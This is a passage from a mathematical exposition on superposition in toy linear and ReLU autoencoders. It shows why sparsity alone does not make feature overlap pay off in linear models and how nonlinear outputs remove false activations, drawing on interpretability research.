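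The right angles follow from this. A share of 1 means that the feature's axis lies entirely inside the subspace. The $m$ kept axes fill the subspace, so it has no room for any part of another axis. The closest $B$ has $a_i$ on the diagonal for the kept features and zeros elsewhere. Undoing the rescaling turns each $a_i$ into a 1, so $M$ has ones for the kept features and zeros elsewhere. The remaining loss is

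$$L_{\min} = \sum_{i \text{ dropped}} I_i\, v_i .$$

For example, take three independent toy features and two hidden dimensions:

| | Importance | $p$ | Variance | Importance × variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | dropped |
| Feature 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | kept |
| Feature 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.042 | kept |

The best $M$ is diagonal with entries 0, 1 and 1, and the remaining loss is 0.031.

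If the $m$-th and $(m+1)$-th largest values of $I_i v_i$ differ, only one matrix achieves the minimum. *A Convex Approach to Frisch-Kalman Problem* (2019) states this condition for general matrices, using the $m$-th and $(m+1)$-th singular values. If the two values are equal, several matrices achieve the minimum, and some of them have overlapping directions.

### What this means for the weights

Tied weights restrict $M$ to the form $W^\top W$, which still allows the best $M$. If $W$ gives the kept features perpendicular vectors of length 1 and the dropped features zero vectors, then $W^\top W$ equals the best $M$. The kept features fit because $m$ dimensions have room for $m$ perpendicular vectors.

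Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis (2015), in *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA*, give a similar argument for an unweighted loss, whether or not the features are correlated. They allow any linear encoder with any linear decoder, and find that one of the best pairs is a matrix and its transpose. ("Sparse" in their title refers to encoders with few non-zero weights, not to features that are rarely active.) When features are both correlated and unequally important, tying the weights can increase the minimum loss.

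The loss determines $W$ only up to a rotation or reflection of the hidden space. The squared weights sum to $m$ in every case, because each of the $m$ kept directions contributes 1. Prieto and colleagues derive the same total for correlated features of equal importance.

The hidden directions need to be at right angles only when the encoder and decoder share tied weights. *PCAE* (2026), a paper on learning ordered representations with autoencoders, gives the general form of the best pair when the two are separate. For uncorrelated features, this form lets the encoder send the kept features to any $m$ linearly independent hidden vectors, and the decoder then applies the inverse. Two kept features could be stored 60° apart, for example, and both would still be recovered without error or interference. Both designs give the same matrix $M$, with no interference between features and no trace of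 the dropped ones.

*From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (Plaut, 2018) proposed a way to recover individual principal components from trained weights. Kunin and colleagues were surprised that this worked, since an invertible matrix can transform the weights without changing the loss. They found in the code that training had used weight decay, which restricts these transformations to rotations and reflections of the hidden space, and these don't affect Plaut's method. With equal importances, weight decay also restores the right angles between the kept features' hidden directions.

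### Principal component analysis

PCA finds directions at right angles to each other and ranks them by the variance of the data along each one. For uncorrelated features with different variances, these directions are the feature axes. If the features are also equally important, the linear model keeps the top $m$ principal components, which are the $m$ features with the largest variances.

Unequal importances complicate the comparison, because PCA knows nothing about them. The remedy is to multiply each feature by $\sqrt{I_i}$ before applying PCA. The variance of the rescaled feature is $I_i v_i$, and the weighted squared error on the original data equals the ordinary squared error on the rescaled data. So there are three rankings that are easy to confuse:

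| Ranking by | Which method uses it | When it picks the same features as the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | PCA on the original data | always if importances are equal |
| Importance | neither | always if variances are equal |
| Importance × variance | PCA on the rescaled data | always |

Elhage and colleagues describe their linear model as learning the most important features, "analogous to learning the top principal components". This is only an analogy because their features all have the same variance, so the original data vary equally in every direction and PCA cannot rank the features. The top principal components match the top features only after the data are rescaled by the importances.

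In the 1980s, Cottrell, Munro and Zipser trained networks with linear units to compress images. The variance seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units, whereas in PCA the first component carries the most, so the connection between autoencoders and PCA was hard to see. Bourlard and Kamp (1988) worked out the best solutions mathematically. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, then explained the even spread. Training finds the same subspace as PCA, but it mixes the components within it by an invertible matrix that depends on the starting weights and looks random.

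None of this work assumed a particular distribution. Conde Mendes and colleagues state this explicitly for a tied autoencoder with one hidden unit. The best weight vector has length 1 and lies along a direction of greatest variance for any distribution of centred data, including a finite sample treated as the whole distribution.

### Can training get stuck elsewhere?

A formula for the best solution doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds it. Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote that superposition is never optimal in a linear model, and suggest proving this by solving for where the gradient is zero. That is only the first step of a proof, because the gradient is also zero at many other solutions. It is zero whenever the model stores any $m$ of the features perfectly, at right angles to each other, and drops the rest, even if the stored features are the least valuable ones. With 20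 features and 5 dimensions, there are 15,504 such solutions.

Baldi and Hornik's main result was that this does no lasting harm. When the encoder and decoder matrices are separate and the values being ranked are all different, every solution with zero gradient except the best one is a *saddle point*, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, so there are no false minima. Kunin and colleagues count the downward directions at a saddle that uses all the hidden dimensions. For uncorrelated features, there is one for each pair of a kept feature and a more valuable feature that the model has dropped. Suppose there are 20 features, numbered from most to least valuable. A model that keeps features 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 has one downward direction, which turns the dimension of feature 6 towards feature 5. A model that keeps the five least valuable features has 75.

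The two features overlap while the dimension turns. When their variances are equal and the angle from feature 6 is $\theta$, the loss from this pair is

$$v\,\big(I_5\cos^2\theta + I_6\sin^2\theta\big),$$

which falls steadily from $I_5 v$ to $I_6 v$ as $\theta$ goes from 0° to 90°. No barrier separates the wrong choice from the right one, and the loss has no dip in between where a shared dimension would be better than either.

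Gradient descent could still stall at a saddle point, as Baldi and Hornik acknowledge. They think this is unlikely when each update uses only one or a few training examples, because such updates differ from the exact gradient.

A more practical concern is that sparse data slows training. In the toy data, the variance is 0.083 at $p = 1$ and 0.00033 at $p = 0.001$, so from the same weights the average gradient is 250 times smaller for the sparse data. Plain gradient descent with a fixed step size therefore needs about 250 times as many steps to get equally far. Someone who stops both runs after the same number of steps may see a difference between sparse and dense data that further training would remove. This may be one reason Elhage and colleagues added the condition "if optimized well enough".

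### The toy experiment

Elhage and colleagues trained the linear model and several ReLU models on 20 independent features with 5 hidden dimensions and importances $I_i = 0.7^i$. *Toy Model of Superposition*, a browser version of the experiment, offers seven activation probabilities from 1 down to 0.001, and its preset for the linear model uses the lowest. At $p = 0.001$, about 98% of inputs contain no active feature, and two features are almost never active together. If sparsity alone could make overlap worthwhile, it should do so at this setting.

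The linear model learned only the five most important features. $W^\top W$ is the identity matrix for those five and zero for the other fifteen. As expected, the biases are zero for the kept features and the mean for the dropped ones. Elhage and colleagues also measure how much feature $i$ overlaps with the others by projecting all the other feature directions onto its direction and adding up the squares. The total is zero for each of the five kept features because each has a dimension to itself.

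Training a linear model at one sparsity level can't show that the solution is the same at every level. The derivation does that, and it also gives the loss. All 20 features have the same variance $v$, so $v$ cancels when the remaining loss is divided by the loss of a model that only guesses the means:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=6}^{20} 0.7^i\, v}{\sum_{i=1}^{20} 0.7^i\, v} = \frac{0.7^5 - 0.7^{20}}{1 - 0.7^{20}} \approx 0.167 .$$

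The five kept features leave 16.7% of the importance-weighted variance unexplained, whatever the sparsity:

| $p$ | Loss when guessing the means | Loss of the best linear model | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.0325 | 16.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0719 | 0.0120 | 16.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.00771 | 0.00129 | 16.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.000777 | 0.000130 | 16.7% |

When the features are dense ($p = 1$), the ReLU model, like the linear one, gives the top five features a dimension each and drops the rest. As the features become rarer, it starts to store more than five. The less important features begin to share dimensions first, while the most important ones keep their own. At first they share in *antipodal pairs*, in which one feature's direction is the negative of the other's. At high sparsity every feature shares space with others, some of the overlaps are positive, and the biases turn negative.

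A smaller example with five features in two dimensions follows the same progression. With dense features, the ReLU model stores the top two at right angles. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two antipodal pairs and drops the fifth. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. The best linear model for the same data would keep the top two features at right angles at all three sparsity levels.

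Elhage and colleagues repeated the larger experiment with 80 features, 20 hidden dimensions and importances $I_i = 0.9^i$. The results looked like a rescaled version of the first set. By the same calculation, the best linear model leaves 12.1% of the weighted variance unexplained at every sparsity level. This is less than the earlier 16.7%, even though the model again keeps a quarter of the features, because the top 20 features here carry more of the total importance than the top five did earlier.

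## Why rarer features do not make overlap cheaper

Overlap between two features makes a linear model less accurate even if the features are rare and seldom occur together. Whenever one of them is active without the other, the overlap causes an error in the output for the absent feature.

### Feature benefit and interference

With tied weights, the loss formula for uncorrelated features splits into two parts:

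$$L = \underbrace{\sum_i I_i v_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2}_{\text{feature benefit}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i\neq j} I_j v_i\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2}_{\text{interference}} .$$

The labels come from Elhage and colleagues. "Feature benefit" is a part of the loss, named for what the model gains by making it small. The term for feature $i$ falls from $I_i v_i$ to zero as the model goes from dropping the feature to storing it fully. In an interference term, feature $i$ is the source and feature $j$ is the output it disturbs, so the term combines the variance of $i$ with the importance of $j$.

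The formula takes its shape from one by Saxe and colleagues, who studied linear networks with a separate encoder and decoder. Up to a constant factor, they showed that gradient descent minimizes

$$E = \sum_\alpha (s_\alpha - a_\alpha\cdot b_\alpha)^2 + \sum_{\alpha\neq\beta}(a_\alpha\cdot b_\beta)^2 .$$

Here $a_\alpha$ holds the weights from an input pattern $\alpha$ into the hidden layer, $b_\alpha$ holds those from the hidden layer to the matching output pattern, and $s_\alpha$ measures how strongly the data link the two patterns. The terms with $s_\alpha$ make $a_\alpha$ and $b_\alpha$ grow and align with each other. The other terms act as a "pairwise repulsive force" that pushes the vectors of different patterns towards being orthogonal. For a tied autoencoder on features of variance 1, $a_\alpha$ and $b_\alpha$ are both the feature direction $W_i$, and every $s_\alpha$ is 1. Elhage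 and colleagues added the importances.

Saxe and colleagues assumed *whitened* inputs, meaning uncorrelated inputs with variance 1. Restoring the original variances changes little, although whitening could have hidden an effect of sparsity by giving rare and common features the same variance. If all features have the same variance $v$, both sums are proportional to $v$, so making features rarer reduces the loss from interference and the loss from dropping a feature by the same factor. For example, compared with storing two features at right angles, storing three equally important features as a triangle in two dimensions avoids the loss of $v$ from dropping the third, but adds interference of $1.5v$. At $p = 0.1$, the triangle avoids a loss of 0.031 and adds 0.046. At $p = 0.001$, it avoids 0.00033 and adds 0.00050.

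If only one feature becomes rarer, overlap with it becomes less worthwhile. The loss from dropping feature $i$ and the interference it causes on other outputs are both proportional to its variance $v_i$, so both shrink. The interference it receives depends on the variances of the other features, so it stays the same. Suppose that two equally important features have variances of 0.1 and 0.01, and the model stores both at full strength along one direction. Each output then has an error equal to the other feature's deviation from its mean, for a total loss of 0.11. Dropping the rarer feature instead gives a loss of 0.01.

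Making overlaps small does not help under squared error, because there have to be so many of them. A space with 100 dimensions has room for far more than 100 directions that are *nearly* at right angles, which Elhage and colleagues mention as one reason to find superposition plausible. But suppose 100 equally important features fill the 100 dimensions at right angles, and the model adds one more feature with a direction of length 1. By Pythagoras, the squares of its overlaps with the other 100 directions add up to 1. The model can spread this out as 100 overlaps of 0.1 each, but $100 \times 0.1^2$ is still 1. Each overlap also counts twice, because the features disturb each other, so storing the new feature removes $v$ of error and adds $2v$.

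Storing the new feature only faintly doesn't help either. If its direction has squared length $\varepsilon$ and the other directions stay fixed, storing it reduces the loss by $(2\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2)v$ but adds $2\varepsilon v$ through interference. For small $\varepsilon$ these nearly cancel, but only because the features are equally important. If the new feature matters less than the others, the added loss clearly exceeds the reduction even for small $\varepsilon$. None of these comparisons depend on $p$.

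### False activations and collisions

The algebra shows that sparsity cancels, but not where the rarity argument goes wrong. Counting the occasions when interference occurs helps to find the error.

Take independent features that are active with probability $p$ and whose values average to zero. Suppose that the directions of features $i$ and $j$ overlap. Whenever feature $j$ is active, it adds $(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j$ to the output for feature $i$. If feature $i$ is absent, the result is a *false activation*: the output should be zero and isn't. If feature $i$ is present, the result is a *collision*, which distorts its reconstructed value. (Interpretability researchers also use the terms alternating and simultaneous interference.)

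False activations of $i$ by $j$ occur at a rate of $p(1-p)$ and collisions at a rate of $p^2$. A linear model adds the same amount to the output in both cases, and the average squared error it causes is the same too, because any products with other features' values average to zero. The model therefore pays for both kinds at the same price, and the rates add up:

$$p(1-p) + p^2 = p .$$

| $p$ | False activations | Collisions | Total | Inputs in which feature $j$ is active |
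|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last column is the number of occasions when storing feature $j$ is useful. In every row, it equals the total rate of interference. Going from $p = 0.1$ to $p = 0.01$ cuts collisions by a factor of 100, but total interference and the benefit of storing the feature both fall by only a factor of 10. At $p = 0.01$, false activations make up 99% of the interference.

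Rare features rarely collide, but this does not help a linear model. Interference in a linear model requires only one active feature and one output, and every output is present on every input. When feature $i$ becomes rarer, errors that used to fall on a present feature fall on an absent one instead, and they are just as large. This is also why the triangle had the same loss on data with no collisions as on Gaussian data, where features collide all the time.

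Values in the toy data are never negative, which calls for a small correction. The bias subtracts the average interference, which leaves a small error of the opposite sign when feature $j$ is absent. A share $1-p$ of the squared interference still falls on absent features and a share $p$ on present ones.

#### The usual explanation

Explanations of superposition often mention only the collisions, as Zhao does in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Zhao temporarily sets the nonlinearity aside and writes the output for feature $i$ as $x_i$ plus the overlaps times the other active features. Most features are zero on any given input, so most of the interference terms vanish, and if the remaining overlaps are small, the interference is small compared with the signal. Zhao concludes that rare features can share a neighbourhood of directions because they are seldom active together.

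Each step is correct when feature $i$ is present, but a rare feature is usually absent. Its signal is then zero, so any interference is larger than the signal. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, represented by random directions of length 1, the squared overlap between two features averages about 0.01. If one feature is active with value 1, the linear output for that feature is exactly right, and each of the other 999 outputs is wrong by about 0.1. The squares of these errors add up to about 10, while a model that returned zero everywhere would have a squared error of 1.

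Choosing the directions more carefully barely helps. Cowsik and colleagues prove a lower bound on interference for models that store all their features equally strongly. At full strength, the interference on each output has a variance of at least

$$v\left(\frac{n}{m} - 1\right),$$

which is $9v$ in the example, against $v$ for dropping the feature. Added up over all $n$ outputs, the bound is $n/m$ times the cost of storing $m$ features at right angles and dropping the rest. That ratio is 1.5 for the triangle and 10 for the 1,000 features, and $p$ doesn't appear in it.

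Zhao's conclusion holds for the monograph's full model, whose output nonlinearity prevents negative values. It would also hold for a linear model if the loss ignored absent features. But the linear formula and the rarity of collisions aren't enough to establish it for ordinary squared error.

### What a ReLU removes

False activations are easier to remove than collisions because the right output for an absent feature is always zero. In the toy data, zero is also the lowest value a feature can take, so adding the ReLU never makes an error larger.

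In the triangle, an input of $(1,0,0)$ gives a linear output of $(1,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, which a ReLU turns into $(1,0,0)$, matching the input exactly. For $(1,1,0)$, the linear output is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-1)$ and the ReLU output is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$. The ReLU removes the false activation of the third feature, but the first two features still reduce each other's output by half.

Elhage and colleagues analyse the ReLU model by grouping inputs by how many features are active. With no active features, the only possible errors come from positive biases. With exactly one active feature, of value 1, the loss is

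$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\text{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)^2 .$$

Without the ReLUs and the biases, this would be the linear model's loss at variance 1. Inputs with one active feature can't contain collisions, so all the interference in the formula consists of false activations. The ReLU removes these whenever $W_i\cdot W_j + b_j$ is zero or less. Negative overlaps therefore add nothing to the loss on these inputs, even with no bias, and a negative bias can keep small positive overlaps from adding to it.

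When a new feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 others, all 100 errors add to a linear model's loss. In a ReLU model, biases of $-0.1$ would remove them all on inputs where only the new feature is active, as long as its value is at most 1. Spreading interference thinly in a high-dimensional space has no advantage under squared error alone, but it helps a ReLU model by making each error small enough for a small bias to remove.

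How well the one-feature formula describes the whole loss depends on $n$ as well as $p$. With 20 features and $p = 0.001$, about 99% of the inputs with any active features have exactly one, but at $p = 0.1$ only 31% do. The rest have two or more active features, whose interference adds up and also affects features that are active.

A recent experiment also shows the preference for negative overlaps. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained ReLU models with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions on a mixture of ordinary inputs and inputs altered to increase the loss, then added up each feature's overlaps with all the others. The totals were near $-1$ for the features the models kept and higher for those they dropped. Elimadi takes $-1$ as a sign of antipodal pairs, but each feature in a triangle also has a total of $-1$, from two overlaps of $-\tfrac12$. The result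 is therefore better evidence for negative overlaps in general than for pairs in particular.

#### Absent and present features in a large model

With hundreds of features, listing the inputs by number of active features becomes unwieldy. Cowsik and colleagues instead follow a single output in a large model whose features all have the same importance and activation probability. The other features' contributions then act like random noise $\nu$ with an approximately normal distribution. If $a$ is the diagonal entry of the reconstruction matrix, $b$ the bias and $u$ the value of the feature when it is active, the loss per feature is

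$$L = (1-p)\,\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\text{ReLU}(a\nu+b)^2\big]}_{L_{\text{off}}} \;+\; p\,\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(u-\text{ReLU}(a(u+\nu)+b))^2\big]}_{L_{\text{on}}} .$$

$L_{\text{off}}$ is the cost of false activations. $L_{\text{on}}$ contains the collisions, together with any distortion of the feature's own value.

The same split for a linear model on zero-mean features gives

$$L_{\text{off}} = a^2\sigma^2, \qquad L_{\text{on}} = (1-a)^2\,\mathbb E[u^2] + a^2\sigma^2,$$

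where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The same $a^2\sigma^2$ appears in both, so a linear model can reduce false activations only by lowering $a$, which weakens the signal as well. The ReLU model can lower $b$ instead. Cowsik and colleagues identify this as the main advantage of the nonlinear model: $L_{\text{off}}$ is the dominant part of the loss, and the ReLU can screen it away.

In the toy data with ten features per dimension and $p = 0.01$, dropping a feature adds 0.0033 to the loss. Storing all of them at full strength in a linear model adds at least 0.0298 per feature, nine times as much. Of this, 0.0295 comes from errors on absent features and 0.0003 from errors on present ones. If a decoder could delete the errors on absent features and leave everything else alone, the loss from overlap would fall from nine times the loss from dropping a feature to one eleventh of it.

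A ReLU can't quite do that, because a negative bias also lowers the outputs of features that are present. In the 512-feature model with $p = 4.5\%$, the trained biases are about $-0.18$ and the diagonal entries about 1.29. Without interference, such a model returns $1.29u - 0.18$ for an active feature of value $u$, as long as this is positive. The output is correct at $u = 0.62$, too high at $u = 1$ (1.11), and zero below $u = 0.14$. The larger diagonal entries partly make up for the bias, but keeping absent features at zero still makes the model less accurate on weak ones.

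Collisions are harder to deal with. When a feature is present, its output receives $u + \nu$, and the noise can't be separated from the signal using that sum alone. The remaining loss is roughly the probability $p$ that the feature is present times the variance of the noise. For rare features at a fixed number of features per dimension, that variance is also proportional to $p$, so the loss is of order $p^2$, like the rate of collisions. The best linear model's loss is of order $p$. Cowsik and colleagues derive the $p^2$ scaling, up to logarithmic factors, for $p$ much smaller than $m/n$.

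The usual explanation describes the ReLU model well. Once the ReLU has removed the false activations, most of the remaining error comes from collisions, which become negligible as features get rarer.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case with more features than hidden dimensions has two features and one hidden dimension. Let both features have importance 1 and follow the toy distribution independently with the same $p$. Each then has variance $v = p/3 - p^2/4$.

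In the linear model, storing one feature and guessing the mean for the other costs $v$. The alternative is an antipodal pair, $W = [1,-1]$. The feature-benefit terms are then zero and each feature interferes fully with the other, so the loss is $2v$. Shrinking the weights helps. If the diagonal entries are $a$ instead of 1, the loss is

$$2v\,\big[(1-a)^2 + a^2\big],$$

which is lowest at $a = \tfrac12$, or $W \approx [0.71, -0.71]$. That brings the loss down to $v$, the same as for dropping a feature, but no lower. This holds at every $p$.

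In the ReLU model, dropping one feature still costs $v$, since the ReLU leaves the positive guess alone. The antipodal pair behaves very differently. With zero bias, its outputs are $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, call the larger value $x$ and the smaller one $y$. The outputs are $x-y$ and 0, so both are wrong by $y$. The square of the smaller of two uniform draws averages $\tfrac16$, and both features are active with probability $p^2$, so the loss is

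$$p^2\left(\tfrac16+\tfrac16\right) = \frac{p^2}{3}.$$

| | Loss | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, one feature dropped | $v$ | 0.083 | 0.0308 |
| Linear, $W = [1,-1]$ | $2v$ | 0.167 | 0.0617 |
| Linear, $W \approx [0.71,-0.71]$ | $v$ | 0.083 | 0.0308 |
| ReLU, $W = [1,-1]$, zero bias | $p^2/3$ | 0.333 | 0.0033 |

For dense features, the ReLU pair has four times the loss of dropping a feature. At $p = 0.1$, it has about one ninth the loss. The two losses are equal when $p^2/3 = p/3 - p^2/4$, which gives $p = 4/7$, so the pair has the lower loss if features are active in less than about 57% of inputs.

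The ReLU reduces the loss mostly by removing false activations. A linear pair with zero bias differs from the ReLU pair only in lacking the ReLU, and each of its outputs is wrong by the value of the other feature. In the linear pair, false activations add $2p(1-p)/3$ to the loss and collisions add $2p^2/3$, which at $p = 0.1$ is 0.06 and 0.0067. The ReLU removes the whole 0.06. It also halves the loss from collisions, to 0.0033, because it returns zero instead of a negative number for the weaker feature.

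In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda argues that antipodal pairs are worthwhile because, if each feature is present 1% of the time, the pair is useful in about 2% of inputs and "terrible" in 0.01%. Nanda specifies that this applies with ReLUs, but in a linear model, the pair also produces a false activation as large as the signal in the same 2% of inputs where it is useful.

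Unequal importances make the pair less attractive. If the second feature has importance $g$, with $g$ at most 1, the ReLU pair costs $(1+g)p^2/6$, and dropping the second feature costs $gv$. The pair then wins only if

$$p < \frac{4g}{2+5g}.$$

For $g = 0.1$ the threshold is 0.16 instead of 0.57. Sharing a dimension risks errors in the important feature to represent one that matters little, so collisions must be much rarer before sharing reduces the loss. This fits the larger experiments, in which the most important features kept their own dimensions longest as sparsity increased. In the linear model, sharing gives a loss of $(1+g)v$, compared with $gv$ for representing only the important feature, so sharing is worse at every $p$ and every $g$.

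Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the activation probability from 1 to 0.01 in the two-feature ReLU case. They trained ten models at each setting, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. They compared the results with the calculated losses of $[1,0]$, $[0,1]$ and $[1,-1]$. Both the trained models and the calculation showed fairly sharp boundaries between dropping a feature and storing both.

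The 4/7 threshold comes from comparing only the named arrangements, and a ReLU model can learn others. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for every $W$ in this case, without biases. For dense features that are both important, he found another solution, $W \approx [0.71, 0.71]$, in which the two features point the same way. Each output is then the average of the two inputs, which is never negative, so the ReLU has no effect and the loss with zero bias is again $p/3 - p^2/4$. Adding this arrangement to the comparison therefore leaves the threshold at 4/7.

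McGrath also found that the best weights can differ somewhat from the idealized ones and shift gradually with sparsity. At $p = 0.1$, for example, making both weights of the antipodal pair 0.7% larger lowers its loss by about 0.3%, and a suitable bias might lower it further. The exact boundary for the ReLU model may therefore differ somewhat from 4/7. In the linear model, no adjustment of the weights can lower the loss below $v$ for two equally important features, because the lower bound from the Eckart–Young argument covers every choice of weights.

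## What nonlinear models gain when the covariance is held fixed

In the toy data, making features rarer also lowers their variance, so a fall in the ReLU model's loss can reflect the lower variance as well as the sparsity itself. We can separate these effects by multiplying every feature by a constant that brings its variance back to 1. Since $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for positive $c$, a ReLU model can keep its weights and multiply its biases by the same constant. Its loss then grows in proportion to the variance, so the share of the variance left unexplained stays the same. We can therefore compare this share across sparsity levels as if the covariance had never changed.

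For the antipodal pair of toy features with zero bias, the share is $2p/(4-3p)$:

| $p$ | Unexplained share, ReLU pair | Unexplained share, best linear pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200% | 50% |
| 4/7 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 5.4% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 50% |

Shi and colleagues describe the same limit in terms of $R^2$, which is 1 minus this share. As two features in one dimension become rarer, $R^2$ approaches 1 with a ReLU decoder, while the best linear $R^2$ is $\tfrac12$.

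Even after the rescaling, the means of the toy features vary with $p$, because the features are never negative. A ReLU model, unlike a linear one, can't always compensate for a shift in the data by changing its bias. Several studies avoid this problem by using features with mean zero at every sparsity level.

### Higher moments

A moment is an average of a product of feature values, such as $\mathbb E[x_1^4]$ or $\mathbb E[x_1^2x_2]$, and its order is the number of factors. Means are moments of order 1, while variances and covariances are computed from moments of orders 1 and 2. *Higher moments* are those of order 3 or more. If two data sets have bounded values and the same means and covariances, any difference between their distributions appears in the higher moments.

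Sparsity has a large effect on these higher moments. The sparse feature that is $\pm1/\sqrt p$ when active has fourth, sixth and eighth moments of $1/p$, $1/p^2$ and $1/p^3$. At $p = 0.01$, the sixth and eighth moments are 10,000 and 1,000,000, compared with 15 and 105 for a Gaussian feature with the same variance of 1.

A Gaussian distribution's mean and covariance determine all its higher moments, which limits what nonlinear models can gain. If $x$ is Gaussian and the encoder is linear, the best guess of $x$ from the hidden vector is a linear function of that vector, so no decoder can beat a linear one. A related theorem in *Nonlinear Multiple Response Regression and Learning of Latent Spaces* (2025) shows that, for Gaussian data, the paper's simplest estimator of the encoder returns the same subspace as PCA, even if the decoder is nonlinear.

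Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on the same distinction. It tries to recover independent sources from a linear mixture. As *σ-PCA* (2023) explains, the covariance leaves a rotation undetermined, and nonlinear methods determine it by assuming that the sources are not Gaussian.

So a nonlinear decoder can beat the best linear model only on non-Gaussian data. Sparse features are one strong example.

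### ReLU outputs

Cowsik and colleagues plotted the loss of the best linear model and of trained ReLU models against $m/n$, the number of hidden dimensions per feature. All features were equally important and equally rare. The best linear model then keeps $m$ of the $n$ features, so its unexplained share is

$$1 - \frac{m}{n},$$

a straight line that is the same at every $p$. The ReLU curve drops steeply at the left edge and stays below the line until $m/n$ is close to 1. The rarer the features, the steeper the drop.

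Their formula for the ReLU loss per feature, once $p$ is much smaller than $m/n$, is of order $p^2n/m$ up to logarithmic factors. Dividing by the variance, which is about $p/3$, gives an unexplained share of order

$$\frac{np}{m}.$$

The numerator is the average number of active features. The linear model's error therefore depends on the number of features per hidden dimension, while the ReLU model's error depends mostly on how many are active at once.

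Cowsik and colleagues compared the two models on the same data, which shows how much the ReLU adds at a given $p$. Dividing by the variance also makes the results comparable across values of $p$.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained ReLU models with 10,000 equally important features and confirmed these scalings. They also found a limit to the ReLU's advantage. Below a critical width, the trained model stores only some of the features and drops the rest, even though all of them are statistically identical. The number it stores is still larger than $m$. The critical width grows in proportion to

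$$np\,\log\frac1p ,$$

and well below it the loss is close to that of a model that drops everything.

With 50 active features on average and 1,000 hidden dimensions, their large-width formula gives an unexplained share of roughly 13%, compared with 90% for the best linear model. The 13% is approximate because the formula describes a limit that 10,000 features don't quite reach.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues reach a similar boundary by a different argument. They prove that a ReLU output with a suitable bias can identify which features of a binary vector are active, with high probability, for up to order $m/\log n$ active features. The theorem also bounds the largest error on any single feature. It doesn't hold the covariance fixed, though, because the variance of a binary feature changes with $p$.

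### Outputs raised to a power

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner study a family of models that gives a more controlled comparison. Each model raises every output of a tied linear model to an odd power $k$. (They use $m$ for the exponent and $d$ for the number of hidden dimensions. Here $k$ is the exponent, and $m$ keeps its usual meaning.) The features are independent and equally important, and their active values are symmetric around zero.

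They measure the *gain*, which is how far the best weights bring the loss below that of a model that always returns zero. For the linear model, the largest gain is $pm$ times the second moment of the active values. For a power $k$ of 3 or more, they prove that

$$\min\!\big(p\,m^k,\; m\,p^{1/k}\big) \;\lesssim\; \text{gain} \;\lesssim\; p\,m^k .$$

The sign $\lesssim$ omits constant factors that depend on $k$ and on the distribution of active values. The theorem also requires more than $m^k$ features and a large enough $m$.

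When $p$ is at most $m^{-k}$, the two bounds agree. For example, if $m = 10$, $k = 3$ and $p = 0.001$, the linear gain is of order $pm = 0.01$ and the nonlinear gain is of order $pm^3 = 1$.

Both gains still include a factor of the variance, which is proportional to $p$. Because $(cz)^k = c^kz^k$, the weights can absorb any rescaling of the data. Fixing the variance at 1 therefore divides both gains by $p$, apart from a constant factor, and the linear gain becomes $m$ at every sparsity level.

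For the nonlinear gain, the paper has a second upper bound that applies when the active values have a density similar enough to a Gaussian (the technical condition is strong log-concavity). Before the rescaling, the gain is then at most of order $m$ at any $p$. Together, the bounds give these orders of magnitude for $m = 10$ and $k = 3$ at variance 1:

| $p$ | Linear gain | Nonlinear gain, lower bound | Nonlinear gain, upper bound |
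|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 46 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 215 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The covariance matrix is the identity in every row, and the features are independent with mean zero. Only the higher moments change from row to row, so they account for the whole increase.

The upper bound $pm^k$ follows from a dimension count. The $k$-th power of an output is a linear combination of products of $k$ hidden numbers, and there are $m^k$ such products. Allowing the model any linear readout of these products cannot reduce the possible gain. Each uncorrelated combination of them can explain at most the variance of one feature, so the gain is at most $m^k$ times that variance. The linear model has only the $m$ hidden numbers themselves to read from.

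This argument also shows how much the hidden constants can matter. Many of the $m^k$ products are the same because the order of the factors makes no difference. With $m = 10$ and $k = 3$, only 220 of the 1,000 products are distinct, so the gain is at most 22 times the linear one, not 100 times.

For the lower bound, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner construct $m^k$ directions whose overlaps are all at most a constant times $1/\sqrt m$. Raising the outputs to a power shrinks small interference much more than it shrinks the signal. Take the earlier example of 1,000 features along random directions in 100 dimensions. When one feature is active with value 1, the squared errors on the other outputs of a linear model add up to about 10. Cubing the outputs leaves the active feature at 1 and brings that total down to about 0.014. (The cube would turn a value of ½ into ⅛, so features whose active values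 vary a lot lose some accuracy.)

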